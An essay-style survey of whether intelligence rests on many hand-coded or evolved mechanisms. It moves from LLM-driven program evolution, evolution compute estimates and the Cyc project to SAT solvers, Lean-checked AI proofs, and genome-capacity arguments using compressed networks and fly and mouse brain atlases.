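Genetic programming came back with a language model writing the new programs. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, keeps a population of programs, scores them and breeds from the best, much as Koza did. It gives the model two or so of the better programs, and the model writes another version. Because the model was trained on a great deal of code, its programs usually run and often make sense.

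One of the problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line, including lines that leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching for the points directly. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would put three on a line. The search took on the order of a million proposals.

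AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can change programs hundreds of lines long and uses stronger language models. It typically needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also wrote a scheduling rule that, according to DeepMind, recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

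AlphaEvolve keeps genetic programming's loop of breeding and testing, but replaces random changes with changes proposed by a language model. The loop still contributes, since DeepMind's team got worse results when they turned the evolution off and always gave the language model the same starting program. Results also got worse when they used only a smaller language model. Random changes were what held Koza's method back, and a faster computer would only have made more of them. Cheap computation helped mainly by making it possible to train a model on what human programmers had written. Researchers have since begun to train models specifically for evolutionary search. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models with 2 to 9 billion weights trained on records of evolutionary searches on 355 problems.

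### What it would cost to rerun evolution

If the brain is a million hacks, people may not need to design them. Natural selection produced them once without any understanding of how they work, and simulating evolution on a large enough computer might produce them again, or produce others as good.

Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation simulating evolution would take in her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Yudkowsky later criticised using the example of Go. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals with nervous systems were alive at any time, most of them as simple as tiny worms, and that each nervous system did the equivalent of about 10⁴ operations a second. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 10⁴¹ operations.

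Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If growth continued at the usual four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2026 took around 2 × 10²⁷. Simulating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations, some 50 trillion times as many. Developers would close that gap in 20 to 23 years at the same rate, but such growth can't go on for so long with anything like present hardware. At the efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, 10⁴¹ operations would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in 100 million years.

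The true figure could be much lower. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and most of those worms contributed nothing to it. A human experimenter could select for intelligence directly and skip most of the waiting. The figure could also be higher, because Cotra counted nervous systems but not the bodies, rivals and surroundings an animal has to deal with. She gave this estimate only a tenth of the weight in her overall forecast.

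Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised a deeper problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). We know that evolution produced intelligence on Earth, but we could not have observed anything else. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in ten billion, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did. In that case, a single rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence. An experimenter would need ten billion attempts on average, which raises the computation required from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵¹.

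Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this bias doesn't affect. Octopuses and crows are both clever, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, when nervous systems were far simpler. People could exist without clever octopuses, so the fact that considerable intelligence evolved more than once suggests that the steps from a simple nervous system to an octopus's are not wildly improbable. But octopuses and humans share any luck that came before their last common ancestor, and no other species has reached human intelligence. The bias therefore weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't refute it. How much it weakens the argument depends partly on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

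Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the evolution analogy itself in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He distinguishes an outer loop, in which evolution changes the genome, from an inner loop, in which an animal learns during its life. Byrnes thinks researchers will write the learning procedure themselves, as they do now, whereas people who expect to rerun evolution imagine a computer searching for it in the outer loop. In his view, researchers therefore take the place of evolution, the genome corresponds to the program code, and a lifetime corresponds to a single training run.

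His main reason is the amount of computation required, since the outer loop has to run the inner one in full to test each candidate. Cotra's middle estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so thirty years of learning take about 10²⁴ operations. Testing a million candidates this way would take 10³⁰, or about 500 times the largest training run of 2026. A person who understands what a learning procedure has to do can rule out most candidates without running them.

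Byrnes's objection is convincing if the inner procedure is fairly simple, as the general learner view implies. If the genome specifies a vast number of separate mechanisms, researchers would have to understand and write all of them, and an automatic search starts to look better despite the computation it needs. The objection therefore does not settle the dispute about the brain, because it partly relies on one side being right.

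Jeff Clune, then at Uber's AI laboratory and the University of Wyoming, had made the opposite bet in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual path, in which researchers discover the pieces of intelligence one by one and then have to fit them together. There could be hundreds of pieces, which is close to the million hacks view. He proposes instead to automate the design of networks, the design of learning procedures, and the creation of ever new tasks to learn from. His argument resembles Sutton's. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones, and he expects the same to happen to learning procedures. He accepts that this will take a great deal of computation but hopes that researchers can find shortcuts that nature did not have.

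Language models may be such a shortcut. In 2025 Clune and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a programming assistant built on a language model rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version on real software problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on, including some that are not the best so far. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50%. The system changed only the code around the language model, such as its tools for editing files, and left the model's weights the same.

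## Cyc and the return of formal logic

If intelligence consists of very many specific pieces, people could also write them down by hand. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, began the largest attempt to do so in 1984. His project, Cyc, was meant to state common sense in a logical language that a computer could reason with.

Lenat's earlier program AM, finished in 1976, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, but then ran out of interesting results, and Lenat concluded that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much more. In a 1991 paper, he and Edward Feigenbaum dismissed hopes of finding "Maxwell's equations of thought", a few laws from which intelligence would follow. Cyc turned something like Minsky's view of the mind into an engineering plan. Lenat's staff would enter common sense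 by hand until Cyc knew enough to learn the rest by reading. He expected it to reach that point around 1995.

### Common sense in logical form

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain Cyc's reasoning with the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Two of the rules needed for an answer are, slightly simplified,

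daughter(x, y) ⇒ parent(x, y)

person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y).

The first means that if y is x's daughter, then x is y's parent. The second means that people love their children. Suppose Ann is a person and Beth is her daughter. The first rule gives parent(Ann, Beth), and the second gives loves(Ann, Beth). Under other rules, a first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and happy people smile. After about half a dozen more reasoning steps, Cyc can conclude that Ann is smiling and list every rule it used.

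Cyc treats nearly all its rules as true by default and lets more specific rules override general ones, because even a rule like "parents love their children" has exceptions. Teachers mostly sit at work, but gym teachers don't, though one recovering from an injury might. The conclusions are only as reliable as the rules, and longer arguments are riskier. If each of ten steps independently holds 95% of the time, the whole argument holds only about 60% of the time.

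Cyc's staff found facts to enter by reading random pieces of text and looking for things the writer took for granted. One of their sentences was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then generalized each fact as far as they could, in this case to "animals have heads", and added that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life.

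Good generalisations greatly reduced the number of statements Cyc needed. Specifying that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. The team instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

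Even so, the work took about 2,000 person-years. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, it produced about 30 million statements and cost $200 million, or roughly $7 per statement.

### What Cyc was used for

Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold Cyc's services to government agencies and businesses. Its clients included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. At the clinic, Cyc helped find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider trading that Cyc identified. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc used a rule that people who sit together know each other to connect them.

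Another project began with statistical correlations between patients' mutations and their diseases. Many of these correlations were coincidences, so Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. For example, a chain from a mutation to early osteoporosis also implied slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

These are useful applications, but ordinary database software and narrower collections of rules can do much of the same work. Some former employees have written online that many of Cyc's answers came from procedures that programmers wrote by hand for the specific client. Outsiders can't easily check this. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus calls Cyc "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation" and considers its secrecy the biggest problem for academics. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata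 with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research because it was a closed system.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed, and it did fail by Lenat's own goal. Lenat predicted several times that Cyc would soon learn by itself, but it never did.

### What faster computers could do for Cyc

Cyc benefited from better hardware. A laptop can now answer many common-sense questions from Cyc's collection almost instantly. But Lenat and Marcus attribute little of Cyc's speedup to hardware.

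In principle, a single general procedure, called a theorem prover, can derive conclusions from any of Cyc's statements, but the number of possible conclusions makes this difficult. By Lenat and Marcus's figures, one step of reasoning from tens of millions of statements could yield tens of billions of new ones, about a thousand times as many. As with a chess program, a much faster computer could therefore look only slightly further ahead. A thousandfold speed-up might add a single step, and Cyc's arguments can run to a hundred steps.

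The Cyc team wrote special-purpose reasoners to speed up inference. One handles chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States" by working out all the links in advance and storing them. Another solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

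The general theorem prover remained as a last resort, until Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. So even Cyc's reasoning, which started as a single general principle, turned into a large collection of hacks.

Faster machines helped even less with writing down the facts, because a person had to notice each one, decide how general to make it and think of the exceptions. Hiring more people didn't solve the problem either. Cycorp found that larger teams generally got less done in total because their work became less coherent.

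Vague concepts are harder still. The argument about Ann depends on a first step being a "significant accomplishment". Most people could say whether a second step, or a first successful attempt at eating with a spoon, also counts for a particular child and parent, but they would struggle to write a rule that gives the right answer every time. In an early version of Cyc, a melted bronze statue was still a statue, because the staff had entered that bronze stays bronze when it melts but not that a statue must keep its shape.

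### Entered and learned knowledge

Language models learn a great deal of this kind of knowledge without anyone entering it, because the text they train on contains the right answer to each prediction.

Lenat and Marcus doubted that this could be enough, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns many pages about cats but no direct answer. When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it got the answer wrong.

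But text also contains common sense indirectly. People write about cats that wheeze, snore or nearly drown, and a network predicts such sentences better if its weights somehow reflect that cats breathe. Today's models easily answer Lenat and Marcus's question. Lenat had also long used puzzles like the one about the wet head to argue that a machine needs hand-written common sense. In 2019 a neural network trained on thousands of similar puzzles answered about 90% of the standard set correctly.

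Their other argument has held up better. Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the source of every rule, whereas a language model's explanation of an answer may not match how it reached that answer. Lenat and Marcus therefore wanted to combine the two, with Cyc checking what language models write and language models translating English into Cyc's logical language. Cyc's staff tested GPT-3 by asking it to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object on a certain date. The result impressed them at first glance, but they then noticed that it treated the date, instead of the person, as what did the touching.

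This refutes the assumption that people have to supply knowledge one piece at a time, which was Lenat's reason for starting Cyc. Intelligence may still need a great mass of particulars, and a large language model may well contain far more of them than Cyc does. Cyc is weaker evidence about the brain than the comparison with Minsky might suggest, because most of its statements are facts, which nobody thinks are inborn, and only its 1,100 reasoners resemble special-purpose mechanisms.

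### Satisfiability solvers

Cyc's theorem prover was so slow because its logical language could express almost anything a person might say. Researchers who worked with a much simpler logic got much further. A satisfiability (SAT) problem has only variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". A SAT solver either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist.

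Chip designers use SAT solvers to look for errors. The variables stand for signals in the circuit. One condition is that the output is wrong, and the others describe how the circuit's parts work. If no values meet all the conditions, the circuit cannot make that error. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question in pure mathematics. Their 200-terabyte proof showed that if you colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, there must be three numbers of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c².

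Trying every combination of values is hopeless, because 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. The basic method dates from the early 1960s. The solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows from it, and then picks a value for another. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

In the late 1990s, researchers added clause learning. Suppose two of the conditions are "not A, or not C, or D" and "not A, or not C, or not D". If A and C are both true, D would have to be both true and false. A solver might set A to true, choose values for twenty unrelated variables, and then set C to true. The old method can reach the same contradiction for every combination of those twenty values, about a million times. A solver with clause learning identifies A and C as the only causes of the contradiction and adds the condition "not A, or not C" to its list,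 so it avoids the dead end from then on.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the contributions of software and hardware by running old and new solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver was given 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes for each problem. The first two rows below show the computer scientist Donald Knuth's versions of the basic method.

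| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic 1960s method | 6 | 4 |
| Basic method with preprocessing | 4 | 45 |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Twenty years of hardware progress made no meaningful difference to the basic method, since the number of problems it solved changed by only two. But with a preprocessor that simplifies the conditions before the search starts, it solved 45 problems instead of 4. An old method that performs poorly on a fast machine may therefore need only one addition to make good use of the hardware.

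The three solvers from 1996 to 2003 solved an average of 53 problems on the old computer and 80 on the new one. The three recent solvers averaged 94 on the old computer and 191 on the new one. Averaging over the two possible orders of upgrading hardware and software, as in the comparison of digit networks, attributes about 55% of the total gain to algorithms and 45% to hardware. Newer hardware alone added 27 problems and newer software alone added 41, but the two together added 138, so about half of the improvement required both.

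MapleSat was the best of the eight solvers on the new computer, but on the old one it did far worse than the other two recent solvers. This again fits Christiano's suspicion that programmers adapt their software to the machines of their day. The comparison probably favours recent software somewhat, because the problems came from competitions held around 2009 to 2012, when the oldest solvers were already out of date.

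Most theorists accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time any SAT solver needs for the hardest problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, even when each condition has only three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved it with an internal AI system and published the proof together with a version that a computer can check. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that this doesn't provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

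### Proof checkers

Lean, a program that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, checks such proofs. Users write a mathematical statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

In Lean, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The argument about Ann and Beth would work like this. Let p be a proof that Beth is Ann's daughter, h₁ a proof that this makes Ann her parent, and h₂ a proof that Ann therefore loves her. The whole argument is then the expression

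h₂(h₁(p)).

Lean only has to confirm that h₁ accepts p and that h₂ accepts the result. The work grows with the length of the proof, and Lean doesn't have to search through all the steps someone might have taken. This is why checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is very hard.

Proof checkers date from the late 1960s, but for a long time few mathematicians used them, mainly because human proofs leave out steps that experts find obvious, and filling them in takes a great deal of work. Slow computers were only a small part of the reason. Thomas Hales and his colleagues worked from 2003 to 2014 to produce a checkable version of his proof about the densest way to stack spheres. Cyc faced much the same obstacle, because someone had to write down what everyone took for granted.

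Volunteers have nevertheless written a library of more than 200,000 theorems for Lean, which shows that entering knowledge by hand can work on a large scale. Mathematics suits this approach much better than everyday life, because its definitions are exact and its theorems have no exceptions. The library is also open for anyone to use and correct.

AI systems then took over much of the writing. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, uses a neural network to suggest proof steps and a search like the one in DeepMind's Go programs to explore them. Lean checks the results. The network learned by trial and error on tens of millions of problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical writing. A mistranslation did little harm, because it was usually still a statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. In Cyc, a mistranslated fact would have led to false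 conclusions.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored at silver-medal level. People had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and the search took up to three days.

### Open problems solved in 2026

Two years later, AI systems were solving some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about how many edges one may have to follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. Huiberts calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

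Warren Hirsch suggested in 1957 that, on a shape with n sides in d dimensions, n − d edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other. For a cube this gives 6 − 3 = 3, the number of edges between opposite corners. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more than Hirsch's limit. Mathematicians then wondered whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n² or n³d, would work as a limit. OpenAI's model proved that none does. The simplex method, a standard way to find the best solution to a planning problem, moves from corner to corner along the edges, so if the shortest route can be that long, no version of the method can always be fast. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a computer has checked the proofs.

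In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its model constructed a space that can be deformed continuously, but not smoothly, into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers state that there are infinitely many.

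The papers contain two different proofs, and Lean has so far checked only one. The other uses a method that Kim Morrison helped to develop as a research mathematician. Morrison writes of this proof in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), "so maybe it is nonsense! That's how late 2026 mathematics works, isn't it?" The remark is partly a joke, but the caution is reasonable when a model can produce proofs faster than people can read them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 188 papers by an OpenAI model as of October 7 and marks the groups of results that have a Lean version. OpenAI warns that some of the results without one "could have issues".

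Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so people still have to. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's whole numbers, because they don't include negative numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a correct proof of a theorem they didn't intend.

### What came back

SAT solvers revive the old reasoning method. A 1962 paper presented their basic procedure as a program for proving theorems, and today's solvers still follow it, with clause learning and much else added. Lean can call CaDiCaL, one of the solvers in the table, for some kinds of proof step.

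In AlphaProof, a neural network does most of what the old theorem provers were meant to do by blind search. As with genetic programming, cheap computation helped mainly by making it possible to train the network.

The older tradition survives most clearly in its standard of correctness, which requires every step to follow from explicit rules. This standard also helps to produce proofs. AlphaProof could practise on millions of problems only because Lean could check its proofs without a human marker.

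Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, notes that a program can easily generate endless true theorems from a set of axioms, but that it is an open question which ones mathematicians would find interesting. AM was an early attempt to identify the interesting ones, and Wolfram wonders whether some of its rules of thumb might still be worth pursuing.

Lenat and Marcus had hoped for a similar partnership between language models and logic in everyday matters. A checker could confirm that Ann's smile follows from the rules about parents and first steps, but someone would still have to judge whether those rules hold for Ann.

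## How many special mechanisms the genome could specify

If evolution built the brain from special-purpose mechanisms, the genome has to contain instructions for all of them, and the genome is small. At only 40 bytes each, Cyc's 30 million statements would take up 1.2 gigabytes, more than the human genome can hold.

Carmack's confidence that intelligence needs little code comes largely from the small size of the genome. He told Dallas Innovates that a person's entire DNA is less than a gigabyte of information, and that the brain's share is "like 40 megabytes, and it's not tightly coded". These instructions produce about 86 billion neurons with perhaps 100 trillion connections. Carmack compares this with the language model GPT-3, whose core program has only thousands of lines, although training fills in more than 100 billion weights.

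### Forty bytes for each mechanism

DNA is a long string of units called base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it can store 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it can store about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. If the brain's share is 40 megabytes and the brain has a million special-purpose mechanisms, each mechanism gets 40 bytes, or 320 bits.

That is very little for the description of a circuit. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, so picking out one of them takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37, bits. Forty bytes are enough to specify where eight connections lead. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, uses the same 37 bits to calculate how long a complete list of the brain's connections would be:

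10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, and more than ten million times Carmack's 40 megabytes.

The genome therefore cannot list the connections one by one, but it could still describe a million mechanisms if they share parts. Suppose it describes a library of 1,000 small circuits at 1,000 bytes each, which takes up one megabyte. Identifying one circuit then takes only 10 bits. The remaining 39 bytes per mechanism are enough to identify 15 circuits and use another 10 bits to specify where each one goes. A rule can also be much shorter than the wiring it produces. Zador's example is a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which wires up a grid of any size, though a grid is much simpler than a brain.

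The size of the genome also doesn't show that the program for intelligence is as short as Carmack expects. Forty megabytes is enough for a million 40-character lines of code, or one line per hack, whereas he expects a few tens of thousands of lines. The genome might encode information loosely, which could explain the difference, but he doesn't estimate how loosely.

He gives no source for the 40 megabytes either. One way to check the figure is against the share of the genome that natural selection preserves, since mutations elsewhere mostly make no difference. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated this share at about 8.2% by comparing the human genome with those of other mammals. By that estimate, the useful part of the genome is about 64 megabytes for the whole body. Many genes work both in the brain and in other organs, so 40 megabytes is a reasonable guess for everything the brain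 uses, but the part that only the brain uses must be smaller.

### Instincts that have to fit into the genome

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, does much the same arithmetic as Carmack, who infers from it that the brain is a simple program that learns. But Zador argues that animals do not learn most of what they do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt from the start. Mice react defensively when a shape above them grows rapidly larger, as an attacking bird would, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. A day-old animal has had too little experience to learn such behaviour, even with an excellent learning procedure.

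Natural selection favours inborn ability when it is as good as learned ability. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. One reaches 98% of that level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning. More of the slow learners die during that month and the survivors reproduce later, so the species with the inborn ability replaces them. Learning is more useful when the world changes too fast for the genome to adapt. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows near its home.

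Burrowing in deer mice is one of the clearest examples of inborn behaviour in a mammal. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Zador reports that pups raised by mothers of another species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

In 2013 Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra traced part of the difference to particular regions of the genome. One species digs a long entrance tunnel and a second tunnel for escape. The other digs only a short entrance tunnel. The team interbred the two and compared the descendants' burrows with their DNA. Three regions affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and a separate one affected whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel.

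Evolution can apparently add a piece to a behaviour with very few genetic changes, which fits the idea of many separate mechanisms. But a cross like this detects only differences between the two species. Both can dig, so the cross doesn't show how much of the genome a mouse needs to dig at all.

How closely a genome can specify such behaviour depends on the size of the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table of which neuron connects to which would take about 91,000 bits (302²), and the worm's genome can hold 200 million bits. The human genome is only about 30 times as large, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. Zador concludes that the genome can specify only general rules for wiring a large brain, and that every inborn ability has to be passed on through this "genomic bottleneck".

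He suspects the bottleneck is useful. A short description has no room for details that helped in only one setting, so it should favour rules that work in many. He points out that evolution could have allowed more room, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak support, because such giant genomes are mostly repeated sequences, which probably add little information.

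Zador's view also implies that training a neural network should be compared with evolution and childhood learning together, because a network normally starts from random weights. Sutskever complains that models generalise much worse than people, and part of that gap may come from what people have at birth rather than from how they learn.

### Squeezing a trained network into a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, (2024) tested whether a network that works well can have a short description. They gave every unit in a neural network a label of binary digits, which stand for molecules that a neuron either has or lacks. A much smaller network served as the genome. It takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units fills in the weights of the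 large network.

A small network cannot reproduce every set of weights, so the team trained the two networks together. They trained the large network briefly on its task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as possible, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated these steps. After 500 rounds, the large network had weights that worked well and had a short description.

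The digit-reading network had 636,010 weights, and after ordinary training it correctly identified 98% of MNIST digits it had not seen. A version built from only 1,973 numbers got 94% right with no further training, and one built from 613 numbers got 79%. Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing, so the ability depended on how the weights were arranged.

Photographs were harder. A network with 1.4 million weights sorted them into ten categories with 89% accuracy after ordinary training, and a version built from about 15,000 numbers started at 76%. A network with 3.3 million weights that played the Atari game *BeamRider* kept nearly all its skill when rebuilt from about 920 numbers.

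An evolved electronic circuit shows how little information can specify a useful mechanism. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. The evolved settings came to 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes. The circuit used just 37 logic gates, partly by exploiting physical quirks of the chip, so it behaved differently on another chip of the same design. Byrnes, the critic of the evolution analogy, discusses the circuit in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*.

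These cases give a rough idea of how many separate mechanisms would fit into 40 megabytes. The table allows 4 bytes for each number in the compressed networks.

| Mechanism | Length of description | Number that fit in 40 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for a million mechanisms | 40 bytes | 1,000,000 |
| Thompson's tone detector | 225 bytes | about 180,000 |
| Digit reader, 79% correct | 2,500 bytes | about 16,000 |
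| *BeamRider* player | 3,700 bytes | about 11,000 |
| Digit reader, 94% correct | 7,900 bytes | about 5,000 |
| Photograph sorter, 76% correct | 60,000 bytes | about 670 |

By this estimate, the genome has room for thousands of moderately complex mechanisms that share nothing, but a million would fit only if they were extremely simple or overlapped heavily. Storing the networks' numbers less precisely would raise their counts severalfold. But the table doesn't count the information in each network's layout, which Shuvaev and colleagues chose themselves. Without compression, only 15 of the digit readers would fit.

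The experiments only partly support Zador's idea that the bottleneck is useful. On the photographs, the compressed network had a head start but then learned no faster than an ordinary one. A network compressed for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

The results were better when the team moved a network from photographs to house numbers. When they transferred only its first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed one. Uncompressed networks controlling a simulated cheetah often learned to make it tumble forward or slide on its back. The compressed ones made it run normally, and they adapted much faster when the team increased gravity by half.

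The largest compression that kept most of a network's skill was about 3,600-fold, but the brain would need several hundred thousandfold. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the labels need only one more binary digit each time the number of neurons doubles, so the shortest possible description grows very slowly. That doesn't show that a brain-sized network with useful inborn abilities can have such a short description. Their procedure also passes what the large network has learned back to its genome, which animals cannot do. The researchers accept that this is unrealistic but think that natural selection eventually has a similar effect.

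Real genomes also leave part of the wiring to chance. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) extends the method so that a single genome produces a range of networks. Researchers can now see how much of the wiring varies between individual fruit flies.

### Every neuron in a fly

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues mapped the complete brain of a female fruit fly from electron microscope images (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). The brain has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal each other. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues sorted the neurons into 8,453 types (*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, 2024). They counted a group of neurons as a type if each neuron in it resembled neurons in another fly's brain more closely than it resembled any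 other neuron in its own.

Much of the fly's brain is close to a collection of individually specified parts. Schlegel and colleagues matched 3,643 neuron types between the two sides of this brain and part of a second fly's. Of these types, 59% consisted of a single neuron on each side. Development is also very precise. The left and right sides differed by only 27 in the number of neurons that lie entirely within the central brain.

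Strong connections are similar from fly to fly. If one neuron type makes more than ten synapses onto another on one side of a brain, the same connection appears on the other side, or in the other fly, more than 90% of the time. A connection with one synapse in the second fly has only a 42% chance of appearing on a given side of the first fly's brain.

Even a fly's genome is too small to list the synapses in its brain. Naming one of 139,255 neurons takes about 17 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would take 116 megabytes, but the genome holds only about 45 megabytes. Rules that connect whole types of neuron need far less space. The matched types have about 573,000 connections between them, counting any that appeared on at least one of the three sides compared. Naming the two types at the ends of a connection takes 24 bits, so the list comes to 1.7 megabytes. The connections with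 more than ten synapses contain 79% of all the synapses, and listing only those would take less than 0.3 megabytes. These figures don't include the instructions for making each type of neuron.

The fly's main centre for learning, the mushroom body, has a different design. Its principal neurons, the Kenyon cells, number about 2,600 on each side of the mapped brain but belong to only five main types. Signals about smells reach most of them in a largely random pattern. The second fly had only 1,917 Kenyon cells on the side researchers mapped, so their exact number doesn't seem to matter much either. Random inputs suit learning because they let the fly attach a meaning to almost any combination of smells.

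Repetition is not always a sign of learning, however. Many cell types in the parts of the fly's brain behind its eyes also have many neurons, because the fly has to do the same calculation for every part of its view. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* finds that most of the newly discovered types there have 10 to 100 neurons each.

The number of types also depends on how finely researchers divide them. Those who studied the second fly earlier had proposed 5,235 types based on the shapes of its neurons, but Schlegel and colleagues could not find about a third of those types in the new brain.

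### The variety of cells in mice and people

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram for a mammal. Instead, researchers have grouped neurons by which of their genes are active. In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain based on millions of cells. Zizhen Yao and colleagues sorted the cells in their atlas into 5,322 groups. The same year Kimberly Siletti and colleagues divided more than three million cells from three human brains into 461 groups and 3,313 subgroups.

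*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of the mouse atlases, reports that this variety is greatest deep beneath the cortex. The richest regions include the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, body temperature and much else. The human atlas also has an unusually wide variety of neurons in parts of the brainstem. Neuroscientists had expected much of the variety to be in the cortex, and one of them, Richard Masland, estimated that the cortex alone might contain 1,000 types of cell. The cortex has vastly more neurons than the hypothalamus, but its regions consist largely of the same types, with modest variations. The same is true of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement.

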